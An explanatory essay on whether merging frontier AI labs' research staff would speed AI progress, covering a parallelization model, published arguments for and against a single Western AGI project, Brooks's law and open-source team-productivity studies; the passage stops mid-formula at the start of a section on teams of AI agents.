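# Team size, coordination costs and the effect of merging frontier AI labs' research staff

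## What merging research staff means and how its effect is measured

A frontier lab is a company or institute that trains AI models at or near the best current level. The best equipped are OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI divisions of Google and Meta. Each has its own researchers, computing power and unpublished results. Suppose three such labs, with 1,000 researchers each, merged into one lab of 3,000. AI methods might then improve three times as fast, if the work divides cleanly among three times as many people. They might also improve no faster than before, if the extra people spend their time in meetings and waiting for one another's code, or if a single management drops lines of work that three separate managements would have continued.

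Some proposals for governing AI would cause such a merger by putting all Western work on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) into one project. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note from Forethought, finds the net effect on speed unclear. Pooled computing power would probably speed up the work, while more bureaucracy and less innovation would probably slow it down.

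### What the researchers do, and how many there are

Researchers at a frontier lab propose ideas, write the code to test them, run experiments and scale up what works. In the podcast interview *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that every month or two he and a colleague go through a spreadsheet of about 300 projects, try to understand each one, and rank them. The ranking determines who gets computing power, and people attempt "backroom deals" to get more. OpenAI uses more computing power for exploratory work than for training its finished models. If three organizations like this merged, they would have about 900 projects to rank, presumably including a fair number of near-copies.

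Chen also resists drawing a line between researchers and engineers, because so much of building a large model consists of making low-level code a few percent faster and getting the numerics right. Some researchers produce a great many ideas, most of them bad and one of them superb, while others are good at carrying out a plan that is already clear. A count of 1,000 researchers therefore includes people with different strengths, and the number depends on whom a company classifies as a researcher.

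AI agents now do part of this work. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, while people still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide what to scale. Fortune (2026) reported that in mid-August 2026 the number of experiments per researcher was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) cites OpenAI figures showing that the agents complete 46% of delegated research tasks that take a person two to four hours, but fail three quarters of the complex coding tasks that concern running finished models.

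Most public staff figures cover whole companies, including sales and product teams. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year, according to Fortune (2026), which cited the *Financial Times*. Mentat's *The first frontier lab files* puts Anthropic's staff at roughly 5,000 in June 2026. Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub* shows that Google DeepMind had many more staff than either company in the autumn of 2025. That comparison is loose because many OpenAI employees do support work, and Epoch AI notes that Google may not count people in the same jobs as AI staff.

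Research staff are a much smaller group than a company's whole workforce. The core of OpenAI's research organization was about 500 people in December 2025. If that number still held the following March, it was about one in nine employees. So 1,000 researchers is a round and somewhat high figure for one lab, and merging three entire companies would bring in several non-researchers for every researcher.

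Even a correct headcount now leaves out the work done by AI agents. OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day a human works. That figure measures running time, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, so it does not imply a threefold gain in discoveries.

### Pooling staff, pooling computing power, sharing results

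Talk of "merging labs" tends to run together three changes that can happen separately.

Pooling staff puts the researchers under one management, with one set of priorities and access to one another's unpublished work, but it doesn't necessarily give them more chips. If 3,000 researchers had to share the computing power that one lab's 1,000 researchers used to have, each would have a third as much for experiments, which would hurt their research. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, a set of interviews with AI researchers, lists computing power for large experiments and the time that experiments take to run among the main potential bottlenecks. Small experiments are an imperfect substitute because some new algorithms work only at large scale.

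Experiment compute is the computing power a lab uses for research and not for serving customers. If three equal labs pool theirs along with their staff, each researcher has the same share as before, but the merged lab can run a single experiment three times as large as any of the three could have run alone. Labs can also get computing power from one another without merging their research staffs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that in 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an xAI data center with computing power equivalent to roughly 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

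The same newsletter estimates the computing power that a pool would combine. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Anthropic probably had a million or more, and xAI had 600,000 to 700,000. Google DeepMind probably used a little under half of Google's four million or so, and Meta's lab probably had less than OpenAI. These totals include chips used to answer customers' queries, so fewer are available for experiments. The totals are also already out of date, because Anthropic's spending on computing power has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

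Labs can share results without merging. Knowledge passes between them through papers, products that competitors can study and imitate, and people who change jobs; economists call this spillover. OpenAI's work on reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, is one example. By Chen's account, it was an unpopular bet when the company made it, more than two years before the interview, and by late 2025 everyone in the field regarded such reasoning as indispensable. Keenable counted 30 publicly reported moves by technical researchers between ten frontier labs from January to early September 2026, with OpenAI and Anthropic each gaining nine. The count is a lower bound because it omits unreported moves. In one of the best-known moves, Noam Shazeer, whose research underlies much of the current technology, left Google DeepMind for OpenAI in June, as The Information reported.

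When labs only share results, one lab's staff may spend months on a problem before learning that a rival already has a result. Merging could prevent this duplication by giving researchers a common plan. But labs that only share results still choose their own approaches, and a merged lab may not preserve that independence.

### The formula

Growth economists commonly relate the pace of progress to the resources behind it with an equation of this form:

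rate of progress = θ · E^λ · A^(−β)

A is the level that technology has reached. For AI methods, one way to measure it is by the computing power needed for a given result. If a new method gets the same result with half the computing power, A has doubled. The rate of progress is the proportion by which A grows in a year. This rate measures output, unlike counts of experiments or lines of code, which measure activity. OpenAI cautions that overall progress will probably not increase as fast as its counts of such activity.

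E is research effort, which combines researchers' input, weighted by quality, with experiment compute. Tripling the staff triples E only if compute triples too. How far researchers and compute can substitute for each other is a separate, difficult problem. The constant θ converts effort into progress and accounts for whatever the other terms leave out. The exponent β describes how fast ideas get harder to find. When β is above zero, the same effort yields a smaller percentage gain at a higher A.

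The parallelization exponent, λ (lambda), measures how much faster progress becomes when more effort goes in at the same time. In most production, doubling all inputs at least doubles the output, since one can do everything twice. Trammell (2026) explains in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this is not guaranteed in research. Two teams may do the same work, and a second copy of the same algorithm is worth almost nothing. Extra effort helps only as far as people can divide a problem into different useful tasks, work on them simultaneously and fit the results together. λ would be 1 if they could do this perfectly and 0 if extra effort were wholly redundant.

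A merger changes E to 3E. The new rate is θ · (3E)^λ · A^(−β), which is 3^λ times the old one. The other terms cancel, so for a given A the effect of tripling effort depends only on λ.

| λ | Tripled effort multiplies the rate of progress by | Time needed for what used to be a year's progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 4.0 months |
| 0.75 | 2.28 | 5.3 months |
| 0.5 | 1.73 | 6.9 months |
| 0.25 | 1.32 | 9.1 months |
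| 0 | 1.00 | 12 months |

The last column applies if effort stays constant apart from the merger. Estimates of λ differ, and the table shows how much the results depend on them.

β matters for how the advantage looks over time. Take λ = 0.5 and β = 1. Immediately after the merger the rate is 1.73 times what it was. Once A has risen to 1.73 times its starting level, the greater difficulty of new ideas has used up the increase, and the lab is back at its original percentage growth. It has still gained. The smaller lab would slow down on the same climb, and would take 1.73 times as long to reach any given level. A one-time merger thus buys a lead over where the smaller lab would have been, and does not buy a growth rate that stays higher forever.

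Coordination costs, the time and quality lost to communicating, training newcomers, dividing work and fitting results together, can reduce both E and λ. If they take a tenth of everyone's effort after the merger, E rises by a factor of 2.7 instead of 3, and with λ at 0.5 the multiplier falls from 1.73 to 1.64. If the larger organization is also worse at dividing up its problems, λ is lower than in the separate labs, and an estimate of λ from smaller groups will overstate the merger's benefit.

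Trammell has a more basic objection to the standard equation. It implies that when λ is above zero, enough effort can make progress arbitrarily fast, which he finds implausible. Adding any number of today's engineers to a robot factory would not double its productivity in ten minutes, because someone has to identify, build and test each improvement, and some steps must wait for others. Likewise, parts of an AI training run cannot begin until earlier parts have finished. He therefore proposes that useful effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, the raw inputs or the "parallelization technology" for dividing and recombining work. He is concerned with AI systems that multiply the research workforce enormously, and he thinks that in the past a shortage of inputs was usually the tighter limit. A merger's threefold increase is small by comparison, but it arrives all at once, and the staff have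 only their existing tools for working together, so the limit on parallelization may matter sooner than the size of the increase suggests.

### Faster than what?

The multiplier of 1.73 uses the single-lab baseline. It compares the output of the merged lab's 3,000 researchers with the output of 1,000 researchers working alone at the best lab before the merger. This baseline is useful to a competitor outside the merger that wants to know how much more research its strongest rival can now do.

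For predicting how soon AI will reach a certain level, the appropriate comparison is with all three labs together, or the whole-field baseline, because the merger adds no new researchers. The other 2,000 were already working before the merger, and some of their findings were already reaching the best lab.

A simple example shows how much the two baselines can differ. Suppose three equal labs each have one unit of effort, and half of what each finds reaches the other two soon enough to be useful. If borrowed results count as extra effort, each lab advances as though it had 1 + ½ + ½ = 2 units, while the merged lab has 3. With λ at 0.5, the merger speeds progress by a factor of (3/2)^0.5, or about 1.22, compared with 1.73 under the single-lab baseline. If all results spread at once, each lab would already advance as though it had 3 units, so the merger would add nothing, and any coordination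 cost would make it slow progress. If nothing spread, the two baselines would give the same answer. The one-half is only illustrative, because the true size of spillovers is disputed.

Real labs are also unequal, which lowers the single-lab figure. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had about 3.4 million H100-equivalents of computing power at the end of 2025, twice what OpenAI had alone. If research staff were divided in the same proportion, merging the three labs would have doubled the best lab's research effort. With λ at 0.5, its rate of progress would have risen by a factor of 1.41, before subtracting the benefit of what it already learned from the other two.

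## Four answers to whether a merger would speed research

The multipliers above depend on assumed values for λ, spillovers and coordination costs. People who have written about merging AI projects disagree about all three, usually without putting numbers on them. Some expect pooled knowledge and talent to speed up research. Others think the overhead of a large organization would cancel the gain, or that a single management team would try too few approaches. Still others think the supply of chips determines the pace of research, so it matters little which company employs the researchers.

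Most of the writers on AI had in mind a project that a government starts or oversees, and they cared more about security, safety or competition with China than about research speed. Their remarks on speed are often short and leave out steps in the argument.

### Pooling secrets and talent

Frontier labs used to publish their key methods but were keeping them secret by 2024, as Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at an AI lab, observed in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. This secrecy is the simplest argument for merging. Suppose one lab has found a way to train a model with half the computing power, and a rival has found a different way to halve it. If the two methods work together, a merged lab could use both and need only a quarter of the computing power, while separate labs would each have to rediscover the other's method first.

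The gain from sharing the two labs' secrets is separate from the one in the formula. It raises A, the level of technology, once, and it can be large even if λ is low. Its size depends on how much the labs' secrets differ, and it is zero if both had found the same method.

Researchers in a merged lab would also share the results of failed experiments. Companies have little reason to announce that an idea did not work, so several labs may each spend weeks of computing time testing the same one. With shared records, the second group to have the idea could look up the result.

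Aschenbrenner himself put more weight on talent. He expected the leading labs to merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his) and a core team of a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. The project would "bring together our best scientists, use every GPU we can find" (GPUs are the chips that train AI models). Such a team would be smaller than the core of OpenAI's research organization alone, and far smaller than a merged lab of 3,000. A small team picked from several labs avoids much of the overhead of a big organization, and its advantage comes from its members' talent and their focus on one problem. If a few people have most of the good ideas, and have more of them when they work together, picking the best few hundred could achieve more than tripling the headcount would.

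Aschenbrenner wanted the project less for speed than because he thought a startup could not protect its models from Chinese espionage and a private chief executive should not command a technology with so much military power. Some of the security measures he had in mind would slow research: extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work inside sealed government facilities and less freedom to leave. He also expected the government to act late and clumsily, as it did before the Manhattan Project. The physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 then, and his colleague Leo Szilard estimated that slow officials had delayed the work by at least a year.

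He forecast that the project would be under way between late 2026 and 2028. By late 2026 the US government had made no known move to merge the labs. The Super Intelligence Force that President Trump announced in October coordinates the government's dealings with AI companies but has no budget or statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). Nationalization was still a demand from commentators, as in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026).

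Berg and Ho (2025) of Epoch AI also expected a gain in speed, writing in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* that a unified national project could "very substantially accelerate AI progress". They imagined a project started by the government that pools private companies' computing power and spends as large a share of national income as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program did at its peak. They estimated that the project would bring the growth of the largest training runs forward by about two years, and that pooling the chips alone would bring it forward by about one, but they made no estimate for pooling staff. Their result therefore supports combining the labs' data centers more than their research teams, and it concerns the size of training runs, which is only part of what makes AI methods improve.

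A reader commenting online on Forethought's note about a single Western project added a financial argument. Competing labs push the price of AI services down toward the cost of running the models and bid up researchers' pay. A sole lab could charge more and pay less, and so reach AGI sooner. The reader, who is not an economist, offered this as a guess. The argument assumes that the lab would spend the extra money on research, which it would have less reason to do without rivals.

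### The overhead of one large organization

In a note for Forethought, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson weigh the speedup from centralizing computing power against the resulting bureaucracy and reduced innovation, but don't settle which is larger. They define centralizing as either merging the existing Western projects or closing all but the leader, so that only one project does pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. They also think China might try to slow a single project, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. An ordinary merger between companies would probably not provoke a blockade, but it could well increase bureaucracy and reduce innovation.

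A reader argued in the discussion that a slowdown was more likely than a speedup. One of the note's authors tentatively agreed, but added that a big enough increase in computing power could reverse that judgment. Another participant, who also considered bureaucracy, guessed that centralizing would speed things up on balance, though none of the three offered measurements.

The note does not explain how bureaucracy would slow research, but the mechanism is familiar. In a bigger lab, more people share the same chips and code, so more decisions need approval, and experienced researchers spend more time explaining things to newcomers. Software engineers know one version of this problem as Brooks's law, which holds that adding people to a late project makes it later.

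The overhead does not have to be enormous to cancel the gain. In the earlier example of three equal labs, each lab advanced as though it had 1 + 2s units of effort, where s is the share of the others' findings that reaches it in time to be useful. The merged lab has 3 units, less a fraction c that it loses to coordination. The merger leaves the pace unchanged when

3(1 − c) = 1 + 2s, which gives c = 2(1 − s)/3.

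If half of all findings spread between labs, the merged lab can lose up to a third of its effort before research becomes slower than it was before the merger. That limit falls to a sixth if three quarters spread, and to about 7% if 90% spread. Provided the merged lab divides up its work as well as the separate labs did, λ affects how large the gain or loss is, but not whether the merger speeds or slows research. Someone who thinks labs already learn most of what their rivals know can therefore expect a merger to slow research even with fairly light bureaucracy.

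Merging also takes time. Aschenbrenner wanted the government to start a couple of years early, partly to leave time for building "a functioning merged lab". Suppose research stops for six months and then runs 1.22 times as fast, the multiplier from the three-lab example. About two years and nine months after the merger began, the merged lab would catch up to where the separate labs would have been, leaving aside the rising difficulty of new ideas. A complete stop is an extreme assumption, but with a gain of that size, even a shorter disruption would take a long time to make up for.

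In another reply to Hadshar and Davidson, a reader argued that management quality matters because two teams with the same computing power can progress at very different speeds, depending on thousands of small decisions, such as whom to hire and promote, which directions to pursue, how to find the fault in a failing training run, and when to clean up old code. The effects of these decisions compound, so a badly run organization with ten times the budget might make less progress than a well-run one. The reader concluded that a single major project would probably be run less well than the best of several competitors.

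If management quality varies at random between labs along a bell curve, the best of three labs will be, on average, 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of five 1.16. A sole lab with randomly chosen management will, on average, be at the mean. If one standard deviation were worth 20% of a lab's output (an invented figure), the best of three labs would produce about 17% more than an average lab with the same resources.

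However, the merged lab's managers need not be chosen at random. The best lab's managers could take charge, although people who run 1,000 researchers well may not be good at running 3,000, and a government might choose by other criteria. Even average managers would leave the typical researcher no worse off, because two thirds of the researchers worked under the other two labs' managers before the merger. The case for separate labs is stronger over several years, because staff and customers leave a badly run lab and rivals copy a well-run one, whereas the managers of a sole lab might not find out that they had fallen behind.

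### Losing independent attempts

James Evans, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, and his colleagues compared small and large teams across more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects. In the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech* (2019), he said research funders should act like venture capitalists and pay for "a bunch of smaller and largely disconnected efforts", knowing that most will fail but a few may produce a major advance.

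Separate AI labs can improve the odds of solving a problem by trying different approaches. Suppose three labs each try a different approach, and each approach has an independent 20% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. A merged lab that pursued only one approach would have to raise that approach's chance from 20% to 49% to do as well, and no amount of effort will make a wrong approach work. But if all three labs would have chosen the same approach anyway, merging them doesn't reduce the number of approaches tried.

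A merged lab could also back three approaches, and Hadshar and Davidson note that teams inside a single project might still race one another. The case for separate labs assumes that a common management would not really allow this, because people who answer to the same directors, read the same internal reports and want the same promotions may come to hold the same opinions. Evans's advice does not settle the matter, because his data describe teams, and a lab of 3,000 people can contain hundreds of small teams. He and his coauthors also accept that some experiments, such as those at the Large Hadron Collider, cost so much that only a single huge collaboration can run them. The largest AI training runs may also require such a collaboration.

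The most forceful claim came from a commenter on Forethought's note, who wrote that centralization "would likely massively slow down capabilities progress". Another participant credited this prediction to John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher. Asked whether central control had slowed the American nuclear program, the first commenter distinguished the bomb from fusion power. Hardly anyone in the West was working on a bomb before the Manhattan Project, so its speed reflects the effect of starting work and is little evidence about the effect of merging existing projects.

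The commenter thinks fusion is the better comparison. In the commenter's account, many fusion projects were running in the 1960s and researchers were learning quickly. Then supporters of the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped device that confines hot gas with magnets, won most of the public money. They had scaling laws showing how performance would improve with size, and they wanted one very big machine instead of many small ones. Progress became very slow, and the commenter suspects that much better designs went undiscovered as a result.

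Others disputed this history. One thought that fusion had needed better magnets, electronics and manufacturing all along, and that its difficulty had probably caused the centralization. Another replied that those advances arrived over several decades and so cannot explain why so many fusion companies appeared at about the same time. This participant roughly estimated from Wikipedia that half of the companies use designs other than the tokamak, some from the 1960s. If that is right, investors thought the neglected designs were worth trying once money came from many sources. That would not show that the designs are better, and nobody knows how fast fusion would have advanced with more varied funding.

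For AI, a similar worry is that a single lab would put nearly all its resources into enlarging the current kind of model. OpenAI's work on reasoning models can support either side. Mark Chen says it was an unpopular bet, and a committee ranking projects for the whole industry might have rejected it. But OpenAI was already large and ranks its projects centrally, so a big organization can sometimes back an idea that most of the field dislikes.

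One participant in the discussion went further and compared a single project with the Soviet planned economy, citing its poor allocation of resources and lack of competition. The analogy is loose, since every frontier lab already plans its own research from the top, and a merger would only reduce the number of plans. Hadshar and Davidson made the point more carefully when discussing whether rising training costs would eventually leave room for only one project. They wrote that running several projects costs more, but that competition might increase innovation enough to make up for it.

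### Computing power as the limit

If the supply of chips limits how fast research goes, it matters much less which lab the researchers work for. Suppose a lab has enough chips to run 100 experiments a month, and its researchers can think of 300 worth running. If it takes on the staff of two similar labs without their chips, it has 900 ideas but can still run only 100 experiments. The new staff help only to the extent that the best 100 of 900 ideas are better than the best 100 of 300. If it instead gets the other labs' chips without their staff, it can run 300 experiments a month, and its own researchers already have enough ideas for all of them.

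Berg and Ho come close to this view, since the speedup they calculate comes entirely from money and chips. Hadshar and Davidson also attribute the possible gain to computing power and list no benefit from bringing researchers together. The spread of AI agents may have strengthened the case. Agents that write experiment code let the same researchers prepare more experiments, which then have to wait for chips, and the agents also need chips to run.

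Pooling chips doesn't give the field as a whole any more of them, though. In the example, the three labs could run a total of 300 experiments a month before the merger, and the merged lab can still run 300. It gains only because it can run larger experiments and has to train one leading model instead of three. How much computing power it saves by training fewer models depends on how much the labs were using for finished models. At OpenAI, finished models get less than exploratory work does.

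The reply about management also applies here, because if chips were the only limit, two teams with identical computing power would progress at the same speed. Researchers still have to choose the 100 experiments, and a team that is better at choosing experiments and learning from them, a skill called research taste, gets more from the same hardware. Berg and Ho point out that before a very large training run, a lab does smaller trial runs to find problems, and these take time however many chips it has. They suggest this may partly explain why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer to train and needed far more human effort than expected.

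People who think chips are the limit have little reason to want the research staffs merged. A lab can rent another company's data center, as Anthropic did with Colossus 1, without combining staffs. A participant in the discussion of Forethought's note went further, proposing that one project do all the pre-training and that more than five companies refine the resulting models and sell access to them. The proposal was meant to limit the project's power, but it would also pool computing power for pre-training, where size probably matters most, and leave later development to independent groups. However, pre-training research would still take place in only one project.

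### The facts that divide them

The disagreement is partly about how fast the returns to research effort fall as more people work at the same time, which λ summarizes. The cause of the fall also matters. If labs are unknowingly repeating one another's work, a common plan could remove some of the waste, and a merger would speed research more than one would predict from the measured λ. A common plan would help little if returns fall because each step has to wait for the one before.

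A second question is whether top researchers make one another more productive. If they do equally good work apart, Aschenbrenner's small core team would gain little from being at one site. They might even do worse together, since researchers who each led a team at their old lab could not all lead at the new one.

The effect of a merger also depends on how much the labs' ideas differ. Labs with different secrets would gain more from sharing them, but putting labs with different approaches under a single plan would sacrifice more variety. Evidence that the labs differ would therefore strengthen both the case for merging and the case for staying independent. If the labs are nearly identical, a merger adds little knowledge and sacrifices little variety, so its effect depends mainly on whether the savings from avoiding repeated work outweigh the coordination overhead.

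The last question is whether chips, people with good judgment, or time is the scarce input. The answer can vary by lab and by year. A lab whose computing power multiplies within a year may run short of ideas worth testing, while a lab with the same staff and a fixed number of chips has a growing list of experiments it cannot run.

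## How coordination costs grow with team size

Whether a merger speeds up research depends partly on how much effort the merged lab loses to coordination. Nobody has published a measurement of this loss at a frontier lab, but software engineers have argued about the same kind of loss for fifty years, and in 2026 researchers measured it in teams of AI agents.

### Brooks's law

Frederick Brooks ran the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s and drew on that experience in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). He gave three reasons for his law that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers have to learn the system, and teaching them takes existing staff away from their own work. Some tasks cannot be divided, and Brooks compared these to pregnancy, which takes nine months however many women are assigned to it. People whose work is connected also have to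 keep one another informed, which takes more time with each person who joins.

Training newcomers can be enough to cause the delay that Brooks's law describes. Suppose ten programmers have 15 person-months of work left, which would take them a month and a half, and their manager adds five newcomers. For the first two months, the newcomers produce nothing and each takes up half of an experienced colleague's time. The team therefore completes only 7.5 person-months of work a month and finishes after two months, two weeks later than the original ten would have. If the original ten had three months of work left, adding the newcomers would not change the finishing date. If they had a year of work left, the larger team would finish in nine months.

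Brooks's limit to late projects matters because a late project usually has too little time left to make up for the time spent teaching new staff, whereas a research program that runs for years can make it up many times over. Merging three labs a few weeks before one of them starts a large training run tied to a launch date would be very close to the case Brooks described, but merging them for discoveries they might make over the next five years would not. None of the researchers would be novices, but if the merged lab adopted one lab's code and tools, two thirds of the staff would have to learn them.

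Indivisible tasks are also less of an obstacle in open-ended research. A program with a fixed specification has a limited number of separate pieces, and once each piece has an owner, another programmer can only slow the work. A researcher who has nothing to add to one question can take up another. The obstacle remains within a single line of research, since people often need the result of one experiment to decide on the next.

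People need to communicate for as long as their work is connected, whether or not the project is late. This is therefore the part of Brooks's argument that applies most directly to a merged lab.

### Pairs, trees and handoffs

A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Ten people form 45 pairs and 30 people form 435, so tripling the group multiplies the pairs almost tenfold. Three separate labs of 1,000 researchers contain about 1.5 million pairs in total. Merging them into one lab of 3,000 raises the total to about 4.5 million, because it adds 3 million pairs of people who used to work for different companies.

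Most of these pairs will never talk. Spending just one minute a week on each colleague would take a researcher 17 hours a week in a lab of 1,000 people and 50 hours in a lab of 3,000. The formula counts possible conversations, and managers spend much of their effort making most of them unnecessary.

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents that work in teams, uses a simple model of coordination costs. If everyone in a group of n people talks to everyone else, and each link takes a fraction c of a person's time, each person spends c(n − 1) of their time coordinating. If c is 1%, the group's total time left for other work is n(1 − 0.01(n − 1)), which is highest at about 50 people. Those 50 have as much time for other work as about 25 people who don't need to coordinate, and a group of 100 has as much as one such person.

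A reporting tree limits the average share of time people spend on coordination, however large the organization becomes. Everyone except the head has one link upward, so 30 people need 29 links and 3,000 people need 2,999. If each link takes a share c of the time of both people it connects, the average share in a tree of n people is 2c(n − 1)/n, which is always below 2c. With c at 1%, people in a tree of 3,000 spend an average of about 2% of their time on coordination.

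The hierarchy that produces this saving also delays messages. If every manager has ten direct reports, a lab of 1,000 fits into three levels below the head, and a lab of 3,000 needs a fourth. A message between researchers at the bottom of different branches may have to go all the way up to the head and back down, which takes six handoffs in the smaller lab and eight in the larger one. If each handoff waits three days for the next meeting, the message takes 18 days in the smaller lab and 24 in the larger one. Zarov and colleagues note that the managers in the middle can also become overloaded because so much passes through them.

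Detail also gets lost as work passes from person to person. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), an economic model from Google DeepMind, attributes this partly to tacit knowledge. People know a great deal about their work that they cannot easily put into words, so they hand over a summary. If every handoff preserved 90% of the useful detail, 53% would remain after six handoffs and 43% after eight. In AI research, the lost detail might be that a method worked only after someone changed an apparently unimportant setting.

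Real organizations mix the two patterns. Small groups talk freely among themselves, and a hierarchy connects the groups. Suppose each of three labs has 100 teams of ten, with its team leaders joined in a tree. Together the labs have 13,797 links. If they merge, keep all 300 teams intact and join the leaders in a single tree, the total rises to 13,799.

A merger that adds only two communication links adds almost no coordination cost, but it would also achieve little. Researchers would learn about a former rival's unpublished results only by talking to people in the rival's old teams or reading what they had written, and two links allow very little of either. Much of the cost of coordination and much of the benefit of pooled knowledge come from the same conversations. A searchable record of experiments partly solves this problem, since a researcher has to write up a failed experiment only once,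 however many people look it up later. But the record still takes time to write and search, and it preserves only what the author thought worth recording.

Brooks's own remedy was the "surgical team", in which a few experts write most of the code and everyone else supports them. Such a team needs less communication because fewer people make decisions that others have to know about.

### Tests on open-source software

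Open-source software is a good place to test these ideas because anyone can inspect the full history of a project. Developers save their changes in batches called commits, each marked with the developer's name and the date, so researchers can count how many people were active in a given week and how much they produced.

*How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum of its Parts?* (Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi, 2014) divided the histories of 164 projects, each with between 5 and 1,678 contributors, into five-day windows and compared the number of commits in each window with the number of active developers. On average, commits grew as the number of active developers to the power of about 4/3, so doubling the developers multiplied commits by about 2.5. For the Apache web server, the exponent was 1.5, and doubling the developers multiplied commits by 2.8.

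They offered two explanations. One is that each person's work prompts more work from others. For example, a developer commits a new feature, a second finds a bug in it, and a third builds something on top of it. The other explanation is that a few developers produce most of the commits, and a larger group is more likely to include one of them.

These explanations have very different implications for a merger. If developers stimulate one another, bringing more of them together raises total output. But if large groups do better only because they are more likely to include an exceptional person, a merger gains nothing for the field as a whole, since that person was already working at one of the labs. Exceptional contributors do not seem to explain the whole effect at Apache. By Sornette and colleagues' formula, the unevenness of contributions there would give an exponent of about 1.1, well below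 the 1.5 they measured.

An outside cause, such as an upcoming release, could also raise both the number of active developers and the commits each one makes, even if working alongside more people makes nobody more productive. Comparing busy weeks with quiet ones cannot rule this out.

Two years later, Ingo Scholtes, Pavlin Mavrodiev and Frank Schweitzer found the reverse. They studied 58 popular projects, each with at least 50 developers, covering more than 580,000 commits by over 30,000 people. They measured output by the number of characters each commit changed instead of the number of commits, and defined the team more broadly, as everyone who had contributed in the previous 295 days. *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, Maillart and Sornette's 2016 reply, reports the study's finding that weekly output per team member was proportional to team size to the power of −0.86. When a team doubled, each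 member's output fell by 45% and the team's total output rose by only about 10%.

Some of this drop has little to do with coordination. A count that goes back 295 days includes many people who did nothing in the week being measured, and popular projects have more of them. When Scholtes and his colleagues divided output by the number of developers active that week, the exponent was −0.36, which means output per active developer fell by 22% when the team doubled. Team size accounted for only 8% of the variation. They still found signs that coordination was involved. In the projects where productivity fell most steeply, the number of colleagues whose code each developer had to build on also rose markedly as the project grew.

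Maillart and Sornette argued that the two studies looked at different kinds of projects. Of the 164 projects in the 2014 study, 134 had fewer than 50 contributors, whereas the 2016 study excluded projects that small. In their view, output rises faster than team size only up to 30 to 50 people working at the same time, and the 2016 result may hold for larger projects.

In *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, Gut and Goldman (2024) tested this explanation by running each study's method on the other study's projects. The table gives the number of projects in which output per developer rose with team size.

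| | 2014 method | 2016 method |
|---|---|---|
| Projects from the 2014 study | 147 of 148 | 29 of 159 |
| Projects from the 2016 study | 55 of 58 | 0 of 58 |

The numbers differ far more between the columns (methods) than between the rows (sets of projects), so the choice of projects doesn't explain most of the disagreement. Each method mostly gives the answer originally published with it, whichever set of projects it is applied to.

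Gut and Goldman traced part of the difference to two technical choices. To reproduce the 2014 results, they had to discard every 250-day period in which the relationship was not statistically significant, which removes the flattest slopes and so raises the average. Keeping those periods increased the number of projects with falling productivity from 4 to 30, out of 206. The 2016 method probably has the opposite problem, because many projects may begin when one or two people upload a large body of code they wrote earlier, making a tiny team look enormously productive. Leaving out the first 330 days increased the number of projects with rising productivity from 29 to 76.

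Even with both corrections and the same projects, the two methods differ by 49 percentage points in the share of projects with rising productivity, compared with 99 points between the original results. Gut and Goldman did not test the effect of counting a team over five days in one study and 295 days in the other. The longer count lowers measured productivity so much that it may explain a good part of the remaining gap.

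Two later studies that they summarize suggest that the effect of adding people depends on team size. Gote and colleagues sorted projects by team size and found slight gains from adding people below 20 contributors and losses above that. They also found lower productivity where developers spend more of their time editing other people's code, which is harder to avoid in a big team. Murić and colleagues studied only projects with fewer than 20 contributors and found that output rose faster than team size, though the effect weakened beyond ten people.

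Murić and colleagues also calculated an effective team size, which is smaller than the headcount when some members do much more than others. If one member of a team of ten does half the work and the other nine divide the rest equally, the effective size is six. Teams with a smaller effective size were more productive, which fits Brooks's idea of a surgical team.

Evidence from companies shows a weaker effect. Lavazza and colleagues analyzed records of commercial projects and mostly found no clear gain or loss from scale. Two literature reviews, one of 121 publications and one of 99, concluded that larger teams are somewhat less productive per person.

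These studies concern people who change the same body of code, and most of a frontier lab's researchers do not. The threshold of 50 people, at which even the optimists expect the gains to run out, therefore doesn't apply to a lab's whole research staff of several hundred or more. The effect of a merger depends on how many people it puts on the same piece of work. If three labs each have 15 people working on the software that runs training jobs, extra people may help each team, but in a combined team of 45 they would probably get in one another's way. Keeping the three groups on separate problems would avoid this.

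### Teams of AI agents

AI agents might avoid some of the limits of human teams. Copies of one AI model start with the same knowledge, can hand over a complete record of their work instead of a summary, and have no careers to advance. Imas and colleagues built their model partly to study what would happen if agents coordinated better than people do.

Their opening example has only human workers. Twelve coders can form one firm or two firms of six, and a firm with m workers produces, per worker:

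L × e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(y − 1)

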